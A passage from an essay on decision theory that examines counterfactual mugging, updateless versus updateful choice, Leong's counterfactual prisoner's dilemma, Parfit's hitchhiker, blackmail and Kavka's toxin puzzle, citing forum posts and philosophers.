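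The method can also handle predictors who are often wrong. In one example from the same work, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, whose willingness to cooperate only loosely follows her own. Dorothea can treat the twin as someone who runs three simulations of her and, with probability 5/6, does what most of them do. The twin chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, and she gives herself a probability of 1/7 of being the real one. But the method fails for some predictors whose behaviour jumps when the chooser's policy changes slightly. In some of those cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory agree with the best policy.

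### Whose money it is

All these figures assume that the simulated woman wants the real woman to have the money. Omega will presumably switch the simulation off once she has answered. If each woman cares only about herself, paying is worth nothing to the simulated one and −$100 to the real one, so a woman who thinks she is equally likely to be either expects to lose $50 by paying. Nothing in the story makes this selfishness irrational.

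Even if the woman might be in the heads world, she may be unable to affect it. Suppose Omega simulates nobody, but her friend Bill creates a copy of her whenever the coin lands heads and pretends to be Omega in front of the copy. The woman again can't tell whether the coin landed heads. Updateful theories now differ on whether she should pay. A causal decision theorist will refuse, because paying Bill has no effect on Omega. An evidential decision theorist who cares about the original woman will pay, because if she is the copy, her paying is excellent evidence that Omega predicted it.

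Omega might also predict her choice from her genes or from a few facts about her character. *Can CDT rationalise* suggests that she should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because identifying with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. This is hard to accept, since she would have to take seriously the idea that she is an entity in Omega's mind that may have no experiences, while she is having the experience of wondering about it. Someone who can't believe this can rule out heads again once Nesov adds that Omega runs no simulations.

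### A coin that lands both ways

The heads outcome could also be real under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, on which a single quantum state, evolving deterministically, can represent the universe (Finkelstein 2009, *Has the Born rule been proven?*). If Omega's coin is a quantum device, each outcome occurs on its own branch, with its own version of the woman. A single possible world then includes both branches. When she hears "tails", she learns which branch she is on but doesn't rule out any possible world.

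The many-worlds view gives a reason for heads to keep a weight of one half after the coin has landed tails, which Dai's construction left unexplained. On this view, the half describes how reality divides between the branches, and that division does not change when she learns which branch she is on.

But the woman on the heads branch is now a different person from the payer, though they share a past up to the toss. The payer has an ordinary altruistic reason to pay if she would gladly give up $100 so that a stranger could have $10,000. If she cares only about her own future from now on, she has no such reason, even though before the toss she had good reason to promise that she would pay.

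The many-worlds interpretation also has to justify weighting the branches at all, and Finkelstein calls the justification of its probabilities a major challenge. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, three of its defenders, Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, hold that our situation is like that of an observer in a single universe governed by chance. If the likeness extends to choices about other branches, the woman should treat heads as she would if only one outcome occurred, and the quantum coin gives her no new reason to care about it. But their claim comes from a dispute about whether a person should expect to survive on some branch, and an altruist may think that a real woman's $10,000 matters whatever one should expect for oneself.

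Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches, which removes this reason to pay even for the altruist. If heads comes up in only a millionth of the branches, paying gains an average of one cent across all branches and costs an average of almost $100.

### If every possible world exists

One can go further and suppose that everything possible is real somewhere. Benja Fallenstein considers this in *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory and includes a version of the mugging with much higher stakes. Omega has tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. It landed heads, and Omega asks the woman to say "heads" or "tails". If she says "heads", Omega creates an AI that benefits humanity, and if she says "tails", it destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted what she would say after heads, then created the AI if the prediction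 was "tails" and destroyed the world if it was "heads". A policy of saying "tails" therefore has a 99.9% chance of the good outcome, compared with 0.1% for a policy of saying "heads". The updateless choice is to say "tails", even though she knows Omega will then destroy the world she is in.

Fallenstein thinks the case for this is clearer if all mathematically possible experiences exist. The tails world is then as real as the heads world, and the survival of people in it depends on her answer, even though she knows she is not there herself.

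For those who doubt that all such experiences exist, Fallenstein proposes the "logical zombie", a mathematically possible conscious experience that nothing physical produces. If the coin landed tails, nobody ever asks the woman anything, so the woman who hears "heads" is only a logical zombie. Her answer still affects what happens, because Omega works it out. If she reasons "I am conscious, so the coin must have landed heads", the zombie reasons the same way and gives the same answer, and Omega destroys the tails world. Fallenstein had once thought that a person could refuse to pay if Omega's coin was flipped a million years ago and the other result would have turned the sky green, because everyone has always known that the sky is blue and so nobody ever had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein changed position after considering the logical zombies who live under a green sky.

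This would work like the simulation argument if the woman could seriously doubt that she was conscious, but few people can. For everyone else, the zombie case shows only that updating is a policy with a worse average, which a refuser already accepts.

Even if every world exists, the woman still needs to know how much each should count. In some of them No-mega rewards people for refusing, and without weights she can't compare those worlds with the ones where Omega rewards her for paying. Fallenstein allows that some experiences may be "experienced more" than others. That would supply weights, but the woman would still need a reason to think they match her prior.

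In all these stories, either the heads outcome is real or the woman might be in the heads world. Leong asked about a world that she knows is not actual, and stipulating that Omega simulates nobody and that only one world exists restores his case. If she still wants to pay, she needs another reason, perhaps one that comes from her own values.

### Updating as a change in what one cares about

The chooser may care about what happens in worlds that are not actual. drnickbone, a commenter on *SUDT*, pointed out that the post had built this concern into its example by giving the good outcome the same value whether or not the chooser was in the world where it happened. A person who doesn't care about worlds he is not in will say "heads", even if he averages over every world using his prior. Fallenstein agreed, saying that what a person values is part of the decision problem and that constraining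 those values is not the purpose of a decision theory.

Fallenstein notes that even a completely selfless person who updates in the usual way will say "heads", because she wants to do the best for the world and thinks she knows which world it is. To have a reason to say "tails", she would also have to care about people who, as far as she knows, do not exist.

Fallenstein also saw that one can describe updating itself in terms of concern. Let c(w) be 1 if world w fits what the woman knows and 0 if it does not. Updating on her evidence gives policy p the expected value

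$$\frac{\sum_w P(w)\,c(w)\,u(p,w)}{\sum_w P(w)\,c(w)}.$$

If her choice does not affect which worlds fit her evidence, the denominator is the same for every policy, so she can ignore it and maximise the numerator. In the numerator, every world keeps its prior weight, but the ruled-out worlds have a value of zero. In Nesov's game, paying then scores half of zero plus half of −$100, or −$50, and refusing scores zero. Dividing −$50 by the denominator, one half, gives the usual −$100. Her choice is therefore the same whether we describe her as judging the heads world impossible or as no longer caring about it.

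On the second description, the payer and the refuser can agree about every probability, but they care about different things. This description also makes the refuser's change of mind look stranger, since learning how a coin landed does not usually change what a person values. Someone planning ahead might well want to prevent such a change, just as they might want to prevent a drug from altering their values.

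Fallenstein raised the second description and rejected it, partly because of a case in which the woman's choice does affect which worlds fit her evidence. Omega wakes the woman in the year 2100, when humanity has either flourished or died out. It hands her a button only if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that she would not. In the original case, she is tortured if she presses, though Fallenstein later agreed that losing $1 would have made the point. If she is a person who presses, she will hold the button almost only in worlds where humanity flourished. If she gives no value to worlds where she doesn't hold it, she will press, although pressing saves nobody. Updating her probabilities separately for each policy gives the same result. If humanity was as likely to flourish as to die out, she has the same overall chance of receiving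 the button under both policies, so the denominator is still the same for both. The updateless choice is not to press, because humanity's chances are the same under both policies.

Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general, but the example doesn't establish that much. A causal decision theorist can update on having the button and still not press it, since pressing it can't cause humanity to have survived. Fallenstein tested a different method, which treats the choice itself as evidence about which world the agent is in.

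*SUDT* contains another case that seems to favour the prior. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. On heads it asks everyone to say "heads" or "tails", and on tails it asks one person chosen at random. Humanity survives only if everyone asked names the side that came up. A woman who is asked should update to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, and she knows the others would reason the same way. But if everyone asked says "heads", humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. A commenter replied to a similar case that an updateful person should count only her share of responsibility for the result. Here she would divide the value of being right on heads by a million, which brings the odds back to 999 to 1 in favour of saying "tails", so updating is not obviously at fault in this case either.

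A further objection applies however one updates. Utilities have no natural zero, so adding 10 to the value of every outcome should never change a choice. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. An agent that assigns zero value to worlds in which it doesn't exist will press if its world would be worth more than zero, so adding 10 to that world's value may change its choice. The agent therefore needs a view on how good it is not to exist. Updating on a weather forecast requires no such view, which suggests that ceasing to care is not quite the same as updating.

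### Counting ruled-out worlds for less

Dai asked Fallenstein about a position in between, on which a person cares less about ruled-out worlds without being indifferent to them. Let k be the weight she gives to them, where 0 means no concern and 1 means as much concern as for the actual world. With a fair coin, a prize of G on heads and a payment of L on tails, she should pay if

$$kG>L.$$

In Nesov's game, she pays if k exceeds 0.01. In Dai's example, the prize is $101 and the payment is $100, so she pays only if k exceeds about 0.99. A person with a k of 0.5 would pay in Nesov's game and refuse in Dai's, which is probably close to what many people would do.

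This explains their behaviour better than it justifies it. Before the toss, neither outcome is ruled out, so the woman would agree to play for $101. Once the coin has landed tails, she will refuse to pay unless her k is above 0.99. As long as k is below 1, some bets will still produce the conflict between planning and acting that Demski counts against updateful choice. Nothing fixes the value of k either. She might set it by how closely the woman on heads resembles her, but she would then have to explain why resemblance matters.

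Dai also suggested that a person's values might combine a concern for others that stays the same whatever she observes with a concern for herself that changes as she learns who and where she is. Such a person might refuse to pay Omega if the prize would have been hers, but pay if it would have gone to a hospital. This is odd because she would give up real money for patients who never benefited, but not for a version of herself who never benefited either.

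Questions about selfishness drew Dai to these positions. In a comment on *SUDT*, he points out that if somebody copies an updateless agent, both copies still value the first copy's welfare, relative to the second's, exactly as the original did, whereas two copies of an ordinary selfish person would each favour themselves. He thinks this self-favouring is closely related to the intuition that one should refuse. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he was still asking whether people are right to have values that refer to themselves and, if so, why such values would be so rare among agents in general.

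Some people deny that one can care about a world known not to be actual. One forum contributor called it a contradiction in terms, since the actual world is the one a person cares about. This seems to dismiss the idea too quickly. One can consistently rank policies partly by what they would have led to, and people do mind how close they came to disaster, or whether a lottery they lost was fair. The more serious difficulty is that wanting something usually means wanting it to happen, and no one will ever receive the $10,000. A payer has to say that it is worth $100 to her that she would have received the money in the other outcome.

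If she does value that, she should pay, and a refuser can accept her arithmetic. But her reason doesn't apply to people who don't share the preference. Fallenstein calls it "wacky" to stop caring about all worlds where one is not the conscious observer, and doubts that people really have such preferences. But a refuser can still care about her friends, her descendants and strangers on the other side of the world, and be indifferent only to what does not exist. Such a person is easy to imagine, and nothing in this argument shows that she is making a mistake.

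### A trade between possible selves

A payer might hope to persuade such a person by appealing to reciprocity. *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018) describes a poor man who approaches a rich one and says that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor man had resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other man if and only if he predicted that the other man would have done the same for him. He now asks for money. The essay links this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

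The world in which the two men change places is still ruled out, but the poor man is real and the gift relieves his poverty, so the rich man has a reason to give even if he ignores the bargain. When the woman pays Omega, which needs no relief, nobody in the actual world is better off. The LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the benefits of an updateless rule in this game as going to "other possible selves". The rich man may also think it fair to give because he owes something to a person who would have helped him, whereas the woman could only owe it to herself.

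She might still see the payment as her side of a trade. Some forum contributors have imagined agents in different possible worlds who work out each other's reasoning and adopt a common set of preferences, as two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when each can read the other's mind. If the woman on heads would do her part, the woman on tails should do hers. This makes the concern for other worlds less arbitrary, because each side can gain from the trade. But a selfish trader takes part for what she receives in her own world. In Nesov's game, the woman on heads gives up nothing. She collects $10,000 and cannot send any of it to the woman on tails, who can gain nothing from the trade once she knows which of the two she is. For both women to have something to offer, Omega would have to ask for money on heads as well.

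## A two-sided version in which payers end up richer however the coin lands

Chris Leong and the forum member Cousin_it each thought of the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, and LessWrong's wiki credits them both. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the woman how it landed and asks her for $100 whichever side came up. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid after hearing the opposite result. Omega makes this prediction before she decides, and its predictions are never wrong.

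Cousin_it proposed the game when Leong asked what could be wrong with not caring about ruled-out worlds. Leong had thought of the same game that morning.

The woman now has an answer to give after each result, so she has four policies.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Ex-ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
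| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Always paying beats always refusing by $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails. One of those outcomes is actual, so a person who cares only about the actual world can see, without the last column, that always paying would leave her richer. Because the comparison uses no average, it avoids the charge of circularity. Leong valued it for this reason, calling it a mathematical result that needs few assumptions, unlike the verbal arguments he had been rejecting. Some philosophers use an argument with the same structure, about accuracy instead of money, to defend rules for planning one's beliefs.

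Cousin_it could not think of a game with the opposite result, where the person who ignores ruled-out worlds is certain to do better. No such game exists if the payoffs depend only on the policy, not on how the person chose it. If another policy paid more in every world, it would also have a higher average, so an updateless chooser would already have adopted it.

This comparison covers only two of the four rows, though. A woman who pays only on tails gets $10,000 if the coin lands heads, which is $100 more than she would get by always paying. If it lands tails, she ends up $10,000 worse off than if she always paid. She needs a prior over heads and tails to weigh the gain against the loss. With a fair coin, always paying has the better average. But if the coin lands heads more than about 99% of the time, paying only on tails has the best average, and an updateless chooser who sees tails will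 hand over $100 and get nothing back.

### The principle about known facts

Leong designed the game to challenge a principle that most people follow without noticing. If a person knows a fact before she decides, that fact must hold in every alternative she compares. The woman with the umbrella followed this principle once she had heard the forecast.

In Leong's game, the principle seems to recommend refusing to pay. If the coin lands heads, the woman considers only worlds in which it landed heads. Omega has already predicted what she would have done on tails, and whatever it predicted, paying makes her $100 poorer. The same reasoning leads her to refuse on tails, so she gets nothing either way. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

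The game takes its name from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Here the players are the woman who hears heads and the woman who hears tails. Each saves $100 by refusing to pay but costs the other $10,000. Leong thought selfishness was harder to overcome here than in a dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The two women hear different results, so one could pay while the other refuses, and neither can persuade the other to cooperate.

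### Two answers from one way of deciding

A commenter on Leong's post agreed that the woman should pay in this game, but denied that this gave her any reason to pay in the one-sided version. The woman makes the same decision whichever result she hears. If she pays on heads, she can therefore conclude that she would have paid on tails, that Omega predicted this, and that she is about to receive $10,000. She receives all of that money in the actual world, so she doesn't have to care about the woman on tails, whose only role is as the subject of Omega's prediction.

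The commenter compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one person, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The colour distinguishes the copies but gives neither a reason to choose differently from the other, and the same is true of the result of the coin toss.

On this view, the woman can follow the principle about known facts and still pay. After heads, she compares two alternatives, and the coin shows heads in both. If she pays, she would also have paid on tails, so she gains $9,900. If she refuses, she would also have refused on tails, so she gains nothing. The principle implies refusing only if she also assumes that her answer on tails would be the same whether or not she pays now.

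Causal and evidential decision theorists already dispute that assumption in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Leong's game would then be two Newcomb problems, one for each side of the coin. A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because she can't change a prediction Omega has already made. An evidential decision theorist pays if her paying raises the probability that she would have paid on the other result by more than one percentage point, since a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth $100. She can do this even after updating on the coin.

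The wiki's statement that an updateful agent receives nothing is therefore true of causal decision theorists but not of evidential ones. Leong had made the same claim in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, where a commenter objected that an evidential decision theorist also earns $9,900 if the two answers are closely enough correlated. Leong accepted the point and said that perhaps he should have specified more carefully what he was comparing. The same commenter doubted that anyone would learn from the game to look beyond the actual outcome. Someone who pays in this game but refuses in the one-sided one can explain that paying here is guaranteed to be better even on the outcome that occurred.

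Leong at first wanted to treat the woman's two answers as independent, because he worried about letting her use too much knowledge of how she decides. If she knows that she always maximises utility, for example, she may rule out every act except the one she will choose, and then she has nothing left to compare. She can avoid this difficulty here, because she can know that her two answers will match without yet knowing what they will be.

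Leong's own argument also depends on the answers matching. Another commenter proposed collecting the full $10,000 by refusing on heads while maintaining that they would have paid on tails. Leong replied that a person who reasons updatefully after one result must also do so after the other, and would therefore get nothing. That seems right, but it relies on the connection between the two answers. If Leong can use that connection to predict that a refuser will get nothing, it is hard to see why the refuser may not use it when deciding.

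### Asking for $200 on tails

Leong came to accept most of this. He agreed that the principle about known facts doesn't by itself lead to refusal, and that he would have to add a principle of independence. He also agreed that a person might well know that she would give the same answer however the coin landed, in which case paying does get her the $10,000.

Leong then suggested a repair in which Omega still asks for $100 on heads but asks for $200 on tails. Someone who decides consistently might pay $100 but refuse to pay $200, so she can no longer infer one answer from the other. Leong suspected that she would then have to think about whole strategies to see why she should pay.

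The unequal amounts weaken the connection, but surely not by much. Almost any decision procedure that has her give up $100 in the hope of $10,000 will also have her give up $200. For an evidential decision theorist who sees tails, paying must raise the probability that she would have paid on heads by two percentage points instead of one to be worthwhile. *Notes on can you control the past* similarly observes that in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, rational cooperation requires the players to share a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. The woman's algorithm might be to pay whenever the linked prize is much bigger than the fee, which gives the same answer for both fees.

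The repair has more force against someone who relies on the two decisions being strictly the same. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers players who decide in similar but not identical ways. Whether they cooperate depends on whether they use conditional probabilities or a notion of logical causation. A woman who pays only because one algorithm produces both answers may have to ask whether "pay $100" and "pay $200" count as one output. But she already faced a version of this problem when the two cases differed only in whether she heard "heads" or "tails".

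Suppose the two requests were so different that her answer to one revealed nothing about her answer to the other. Paying on heads would then cost her $100 and give her no reason to expect any money. It could help only the woman on tails. Leong was trying to construct this situation, but his argument no longer works in it. Always paying still beats always refusing in every world, but after the toss she controls only one answer, so she can't choose between those policies or get $9,900 by paying. Before the toss she could choose between them, but then an updateful chooser would also want to pay on both sides.

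### A sealed envelope and a million dollars of damage

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (Leong, 2026) presents a later version with higher stakes. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the woman would do after the opposite result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains the game, tells her how the coin landed and asks for $1. After she decides, Omega opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that she would refuse, it does $1 million worth of damage to her. Someone who always pays loses $1 on either result, and someone who always refuses loses $1 million.

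Leong here challenges the assumption that people stop caring about worlds once an observation rules them out. He takes this from a remark by Scott Garrabrant, who thinks every argument for utility theory makes or implies the assumption and that utility theory is therefore mistaken. Leong's game also replaces a reward with a threat, and one commenter pointed out that giving in to threats may encourage more of them. Leong asked readers to assume that nobody will find out and that Omega will never do this again.

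Another commenter said they would refuse, because any punishment would have to come through a version of themselves who doesn't exist. A reply pointed out that the prediction is a fact about the actual world. The person's choice doesn't cause the prediction, but the way the person decides causes both, so someone who refuses should expect the damage.

The reply is right about what will happen to the refuser. It also avoids the original objection to Leong's game, because the reason it gives for paying doesn't depend on concern for anyone in a ruled-out world. It won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who says that a common cause gives her no influence over what is in the envelope. One commenter asked why this version should change the minds of people who already know that they lose money to Omega, and the larger sum doesn't answer that.

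### Weights, and a loss that nothing repays

Leong admits that his game doesn't fully justify averaging over every outcome, though he sees no obvious intermediate position. A commenter sketched one, without arguing for it, in which an outcome counts for less the longer ago it was ruled out. Dai's suggestion is simpler: people might still care about ruled-out worlds, but less. The two-sided game can test this suggestion.

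Suppose a woman gives ruled-out worlds half the weight of the actual one and treats her two answers as independent. Omega asks for $100 as before but offers only $150. Whichever way the coin lands, paying costs her $100 and would bring her other possible self $150, which she counts as $75. She therefore refuses on either result and gets nothing, although always paying would have left her $50 richer in both cases. Partial concern for ruled-out worlds, like indifference to them, can thus lose her money in every world.

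She can avoid this by giving heads and tails the same weights after the toss as before it, but those weights needn't match her prior. A woman who always gives heads nine-tenths of the weight, although she knows the coin is fair, will pay only on tails. She gains $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, an average gain of $25, compared with $50 if she always paid. Her weights look arbitrary, but no other policy does better on both results, so we can't use a comparison like Leong's to show that she is making a mistake.

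In Nesov's one-sided game, the payer does better on heads and the refuser does better on tails, so comparing them on each result favours neither. Cousin_it tried to change this by adding a side bet. If a payer can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss, she can stake $5,050 on tails. She then makes $4,950 on heads (Omega's $10,000 less her stake) and $4,950 on tails (her winnings less the $100 she pays Omega). Whatever bet a refuser makes, a payer can find one that leaves her $4,950 better off than the refuser on both results.

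The bet neatly turns a better average into a certain gain, but it does so by moving money from the heads outcome to the tails outcome. Leong replied that the woman in Nesov's story hears about the game too late to place the bet.

Leong agrees that someone who pays in his game need not pay in Nesov's. He still thinks his game makes the argument for paying Nesov's Omega much more compelling, because it defeats the principle about known facts, which he regards as the strongest objection to paying. But the game defeats that principle only if we assume that the woman's answers are independent. If she drops that assumption, she can keep the principle, and she will then pay when her answer is good evidence of money in the actual world and keep her $100 when it isn't.

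Demski similarly distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which an updateless chooser does better in the situation she is actually in, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which the benefit goes to other possible selves. Nesov's game is mixed-upside. Leong's is all-upside, as are Newcomb's problem and the case of a stranded hitchhiker whose driver will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town.

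## The hitchhiker and the blackmail victim

The stranded hitchhiker comes from Parfit's (1984) discussion of self-interest in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver nearby and promises a large reward, to be paid at home, for a lift. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward will be worse for him, so he won't do it. The driver can tell, and leaves him there. Parfit argues that he can't save himself by deciding to keep the promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

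In the version in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a woman is dying of thirst when Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions, drives up. Ekman, who in this story is as selfish as she is, asks whether she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and Ekman reads her correctly with probability p.

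| Policy | Driver reads her correctly (p) | Driver misreads her (1 − p) | Ex-ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | Reaches town and pays: $999,000 | Dies in the desert: $0 | $999,000 × p |
| Refuse in town | Dies in the desert: $0 | Reaches town and keeps her money: $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × (1 − p) |

Paying has the better average once p exceeds about 0.5003, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than chance. If he is right 99% of the time, paying averages $989,010 and refusing averages $10,000.

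Now suppose the woman has reached town. She can rule out the worlds in which the driver left her behind, and she is choosing between $999,000 and $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist will keep the money. So will an evidential decision theorist, even one who would pay in Leong's two-sided game. Paying in that game was good news about money the player had not yet received, but the woman already knows she was rescued, so paying would give her no further evidence of it. Both theorists can foresee in the desert that they would keep the money, so neither can honestly tell the driver that they will pay.

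The regrouping argument from the umbrella case doesn't apply to the hitchhiker. The forecast in each world was the same whatever the woman planned to do, but what the hitchhiker sees depends partly on her own policy. When the driver reads her correctly, she sees the town only if she is someone who pays. She therefore can't sort the worlds by evidence first and then pick the best act for each group.

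Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed *functional decision theory* partly for cases like this. Someone who follows it asks what would happen if the theory recommended each act in her situation. The LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains why a hitchhiker who follows the theory pays. When the driver questions her in the desert, she predicts what she will do in town by running a model of her own decision procedure. If that procedure leads her to pay in town, the model also showed her paying, so she could truthfully tell the driver that she would pay.

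This explains how a disposition to pay saves her life, which someone who refuses to pay does not dispute. Many readers will also feel that she should pay because she promised her rescuer she would, but that is a reason in the actual world, like the woman's debt to Bob for the losing lottery ticket. To test the appeal to the average, we have to suppose that she feels no gratitude and doesn't mind breaking promises.

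### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Unlike the hitchhiker in the desert, a blackmail victim may do better with a policy of not paying. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and could blackmail him. If he refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out and people learn that she is a blackmailer, which hurts them both. Stormy will therefore approach him only if she expects him to pay. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed.

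Schwarz thinks it is insane to refuse if the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer has already made the demand, so avoiding it "isn't on the table", even though a tendency to refuse might well have kept the blackmailer away. Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, so even a firm refuser may receive a demand. He also assumes that the victim will never be in a similar position again, so refusing now won't deter anyone later. He concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

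His $1 demand is a less clear test than it looks. Suppose ruin costs the victim $1,000,000, and the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability q, threatens only those he expects to pay, and always carries out his threats. If he demands c dollars, paying costs an average of qc, and refusing costs an average of (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only when

$$q>\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000+c}.$$

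The updateless choice is to refuse a $1 demand only if the blackmailer misreads fewer than about one person in a million. If he makes more mistakes than that, the updateless choice is also to pay, and nobody disagrees with Schwarz. The two sides do disagree about a $100,000 demand from a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. A policy of paying costs $99,000 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, but a victim already facing the demand loses $900,000 more by refusing than by paying.

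A LessWrong member called dxu replied to Schwarz that the victim may not be real. On dxu's view, someone who refuses is very probably a hypothetical person in an unlikely or impossible world, and whether she is real depends on her decision. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. If dxu means that the blackmailer might be simulating the victim, that possibility gives her a reason to refuse, as in the simulated version of counterfactual mugging. Without a simulation, dxu's argument only repeats that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, even though this victim is being blackmailed.

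### Who receives the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside from mixed-upside cases, and both stories bear on that distinction. His own all-upside example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can, before deciding, work out what the predictor forecast. In a mixed-upside case, he adds, whether she gains on average depends on her prior.

With a perfect driver, the hitchhiker's case is all-upside. A policy of paying leaves her with $999,000 and a policy of refusing leaves her with nothing, so she can compare the two without averaging over worlds. For this reason, Demski thinks a decision theory might handle such cases with firm guarantees and settle for a compromise in mixed cases, where one world has to be weighed against another.

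An unreliable driver removes the guarantee, and even at 99% reliability the woman is accepting a gamble. In the worlds where he misreads her, a refuser survives and a payer dies, so neither policy is better in every world. Which policy has the better average depends on p, just as the answer in a mixed-upside case depends on the prior.

Part of the division survives, though, if we ask how the person who has to act has fared. A payer who reaches town got there because the driver read her correctly. If he would also have read her correctly as a refuser, her disposition saved her life in the actual world. When a refuser faces blackmail, the blackmailer has misread him, and the disposition that was supposed to prevent the demand is about to ruin him. He is closer to the woman who hears "tails" from Omega, because the benefits of his policy all lie in worlds that are not actual.

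One commenter on Demski's post doubted that the gains go to the chooser in either type of case. The commenter thought the real difference was that in an all-upside case, the chooser's situation would never have arisen if she acted otherwise, whereas the woman facing Omega exists whatever she does. An unreliable driver makes this difference less clear too, because someone who would refuse to pay may still reach town. But a payer who has reached town owes her life to being a payer, and that can seem to make her payment rational.

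### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

The philosopher David Gauthier turned this thought into a principle, claiming that an act is rational if it belongs to a disposition that is rational to have. Schwarz considers Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* closely related to functional decision theory and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention it. If the principle is true, it is rational for the woman in town to keep her promise because it was rational for her to be someone who keeps such promises, and she need not weigh the worlds in which she died.

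Parfit argues against principles of this kind. In one example, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. If the man gives up the gold, the robber may still kill the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit holds that taking the drug was rational and that ending its effects while the robber is in the house would be irrational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

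A defender of Gauthier could answer that a drugged man is not really choosing. Parfit has another example that involves no drug. Two people who cannot deceive each other live on an island. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and he enslaves the other by threatening to set it off. He reliably carries out his threats, even at his own expense. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. Suppose that he can do this only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. He acquires the belief, and his slavery ends. Later, the man with the bomb momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both die.

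Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the belief, because the probable benefit far outweighed the risk. He thinks it was irrational to ignore the threat, because doing so was disastrous for the man and better for no one. But someone who accepts Gauthier's principle will call ignoring the threat the unlucky result of a good policy. The two sides disagree about the coconut example for the same reason they disagree about blackmail, so it will persuade only people who already find the refusal irrational.

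Parfit's more general argument does not depend on one's reaction to the island. Suppose the theory that people should always act in their own interest implies that they should make themselves believe another theory, on which it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is against one's interest. If the self-interest theory is true, the new belief is false, and if the self-interest theory is not true, its implication that people should adopt the belief is no evidence for the belief. Likewise, a fatally ill person may have good reason to pay a hypnotist to convince her that she is healthy, but this does not make her healthy. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that its followers should try to stop believing it, and he denies that this shows the theory to be mistaken.

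This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky's remark that there is little point in studying theories that their own followers would abandon. But it assumes that some theory of rationality is true regardless of the benefits of believing it. Demski could not say what "the right decision theory" means beyond the one that highly capable agents would end up using. If the phrase means nothing more, the comparison with the hypnotist fails.

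In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) separates the benefit from the act even more sharply. A billionaire offers a person $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money arrives the next morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind. She is not allowed to hire a hypnotist, arrange a penalty for failing to drink or make herself forget the relevant facts.

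This is harder than it looks, because she knows that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she expects to change her mind, she does not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that a person's intentions depend on her reasons to act, much as her beliefs depend on her evidence. The money gives her a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with great difficulty.

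Gauthier's principle seems to let her collect the money. If she believes that drinking is rational because it belongs to an intention worth having, she can sincerely intend to drink. But an ex-ante average does not by itself favour drinking. The best policy would be to form the intention and then not drink, which earns $1,000,000 without the illness. She has to accept drinking only if she can't do both. The toxin puzzle also differs from the hitchhiker's case because the scanner detects an intention at midnight, whereas the driver predicts the payment itself. In Kavka's story, nobody can find evidence that winners go on to drink.

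### The strategy she would have bound herself to

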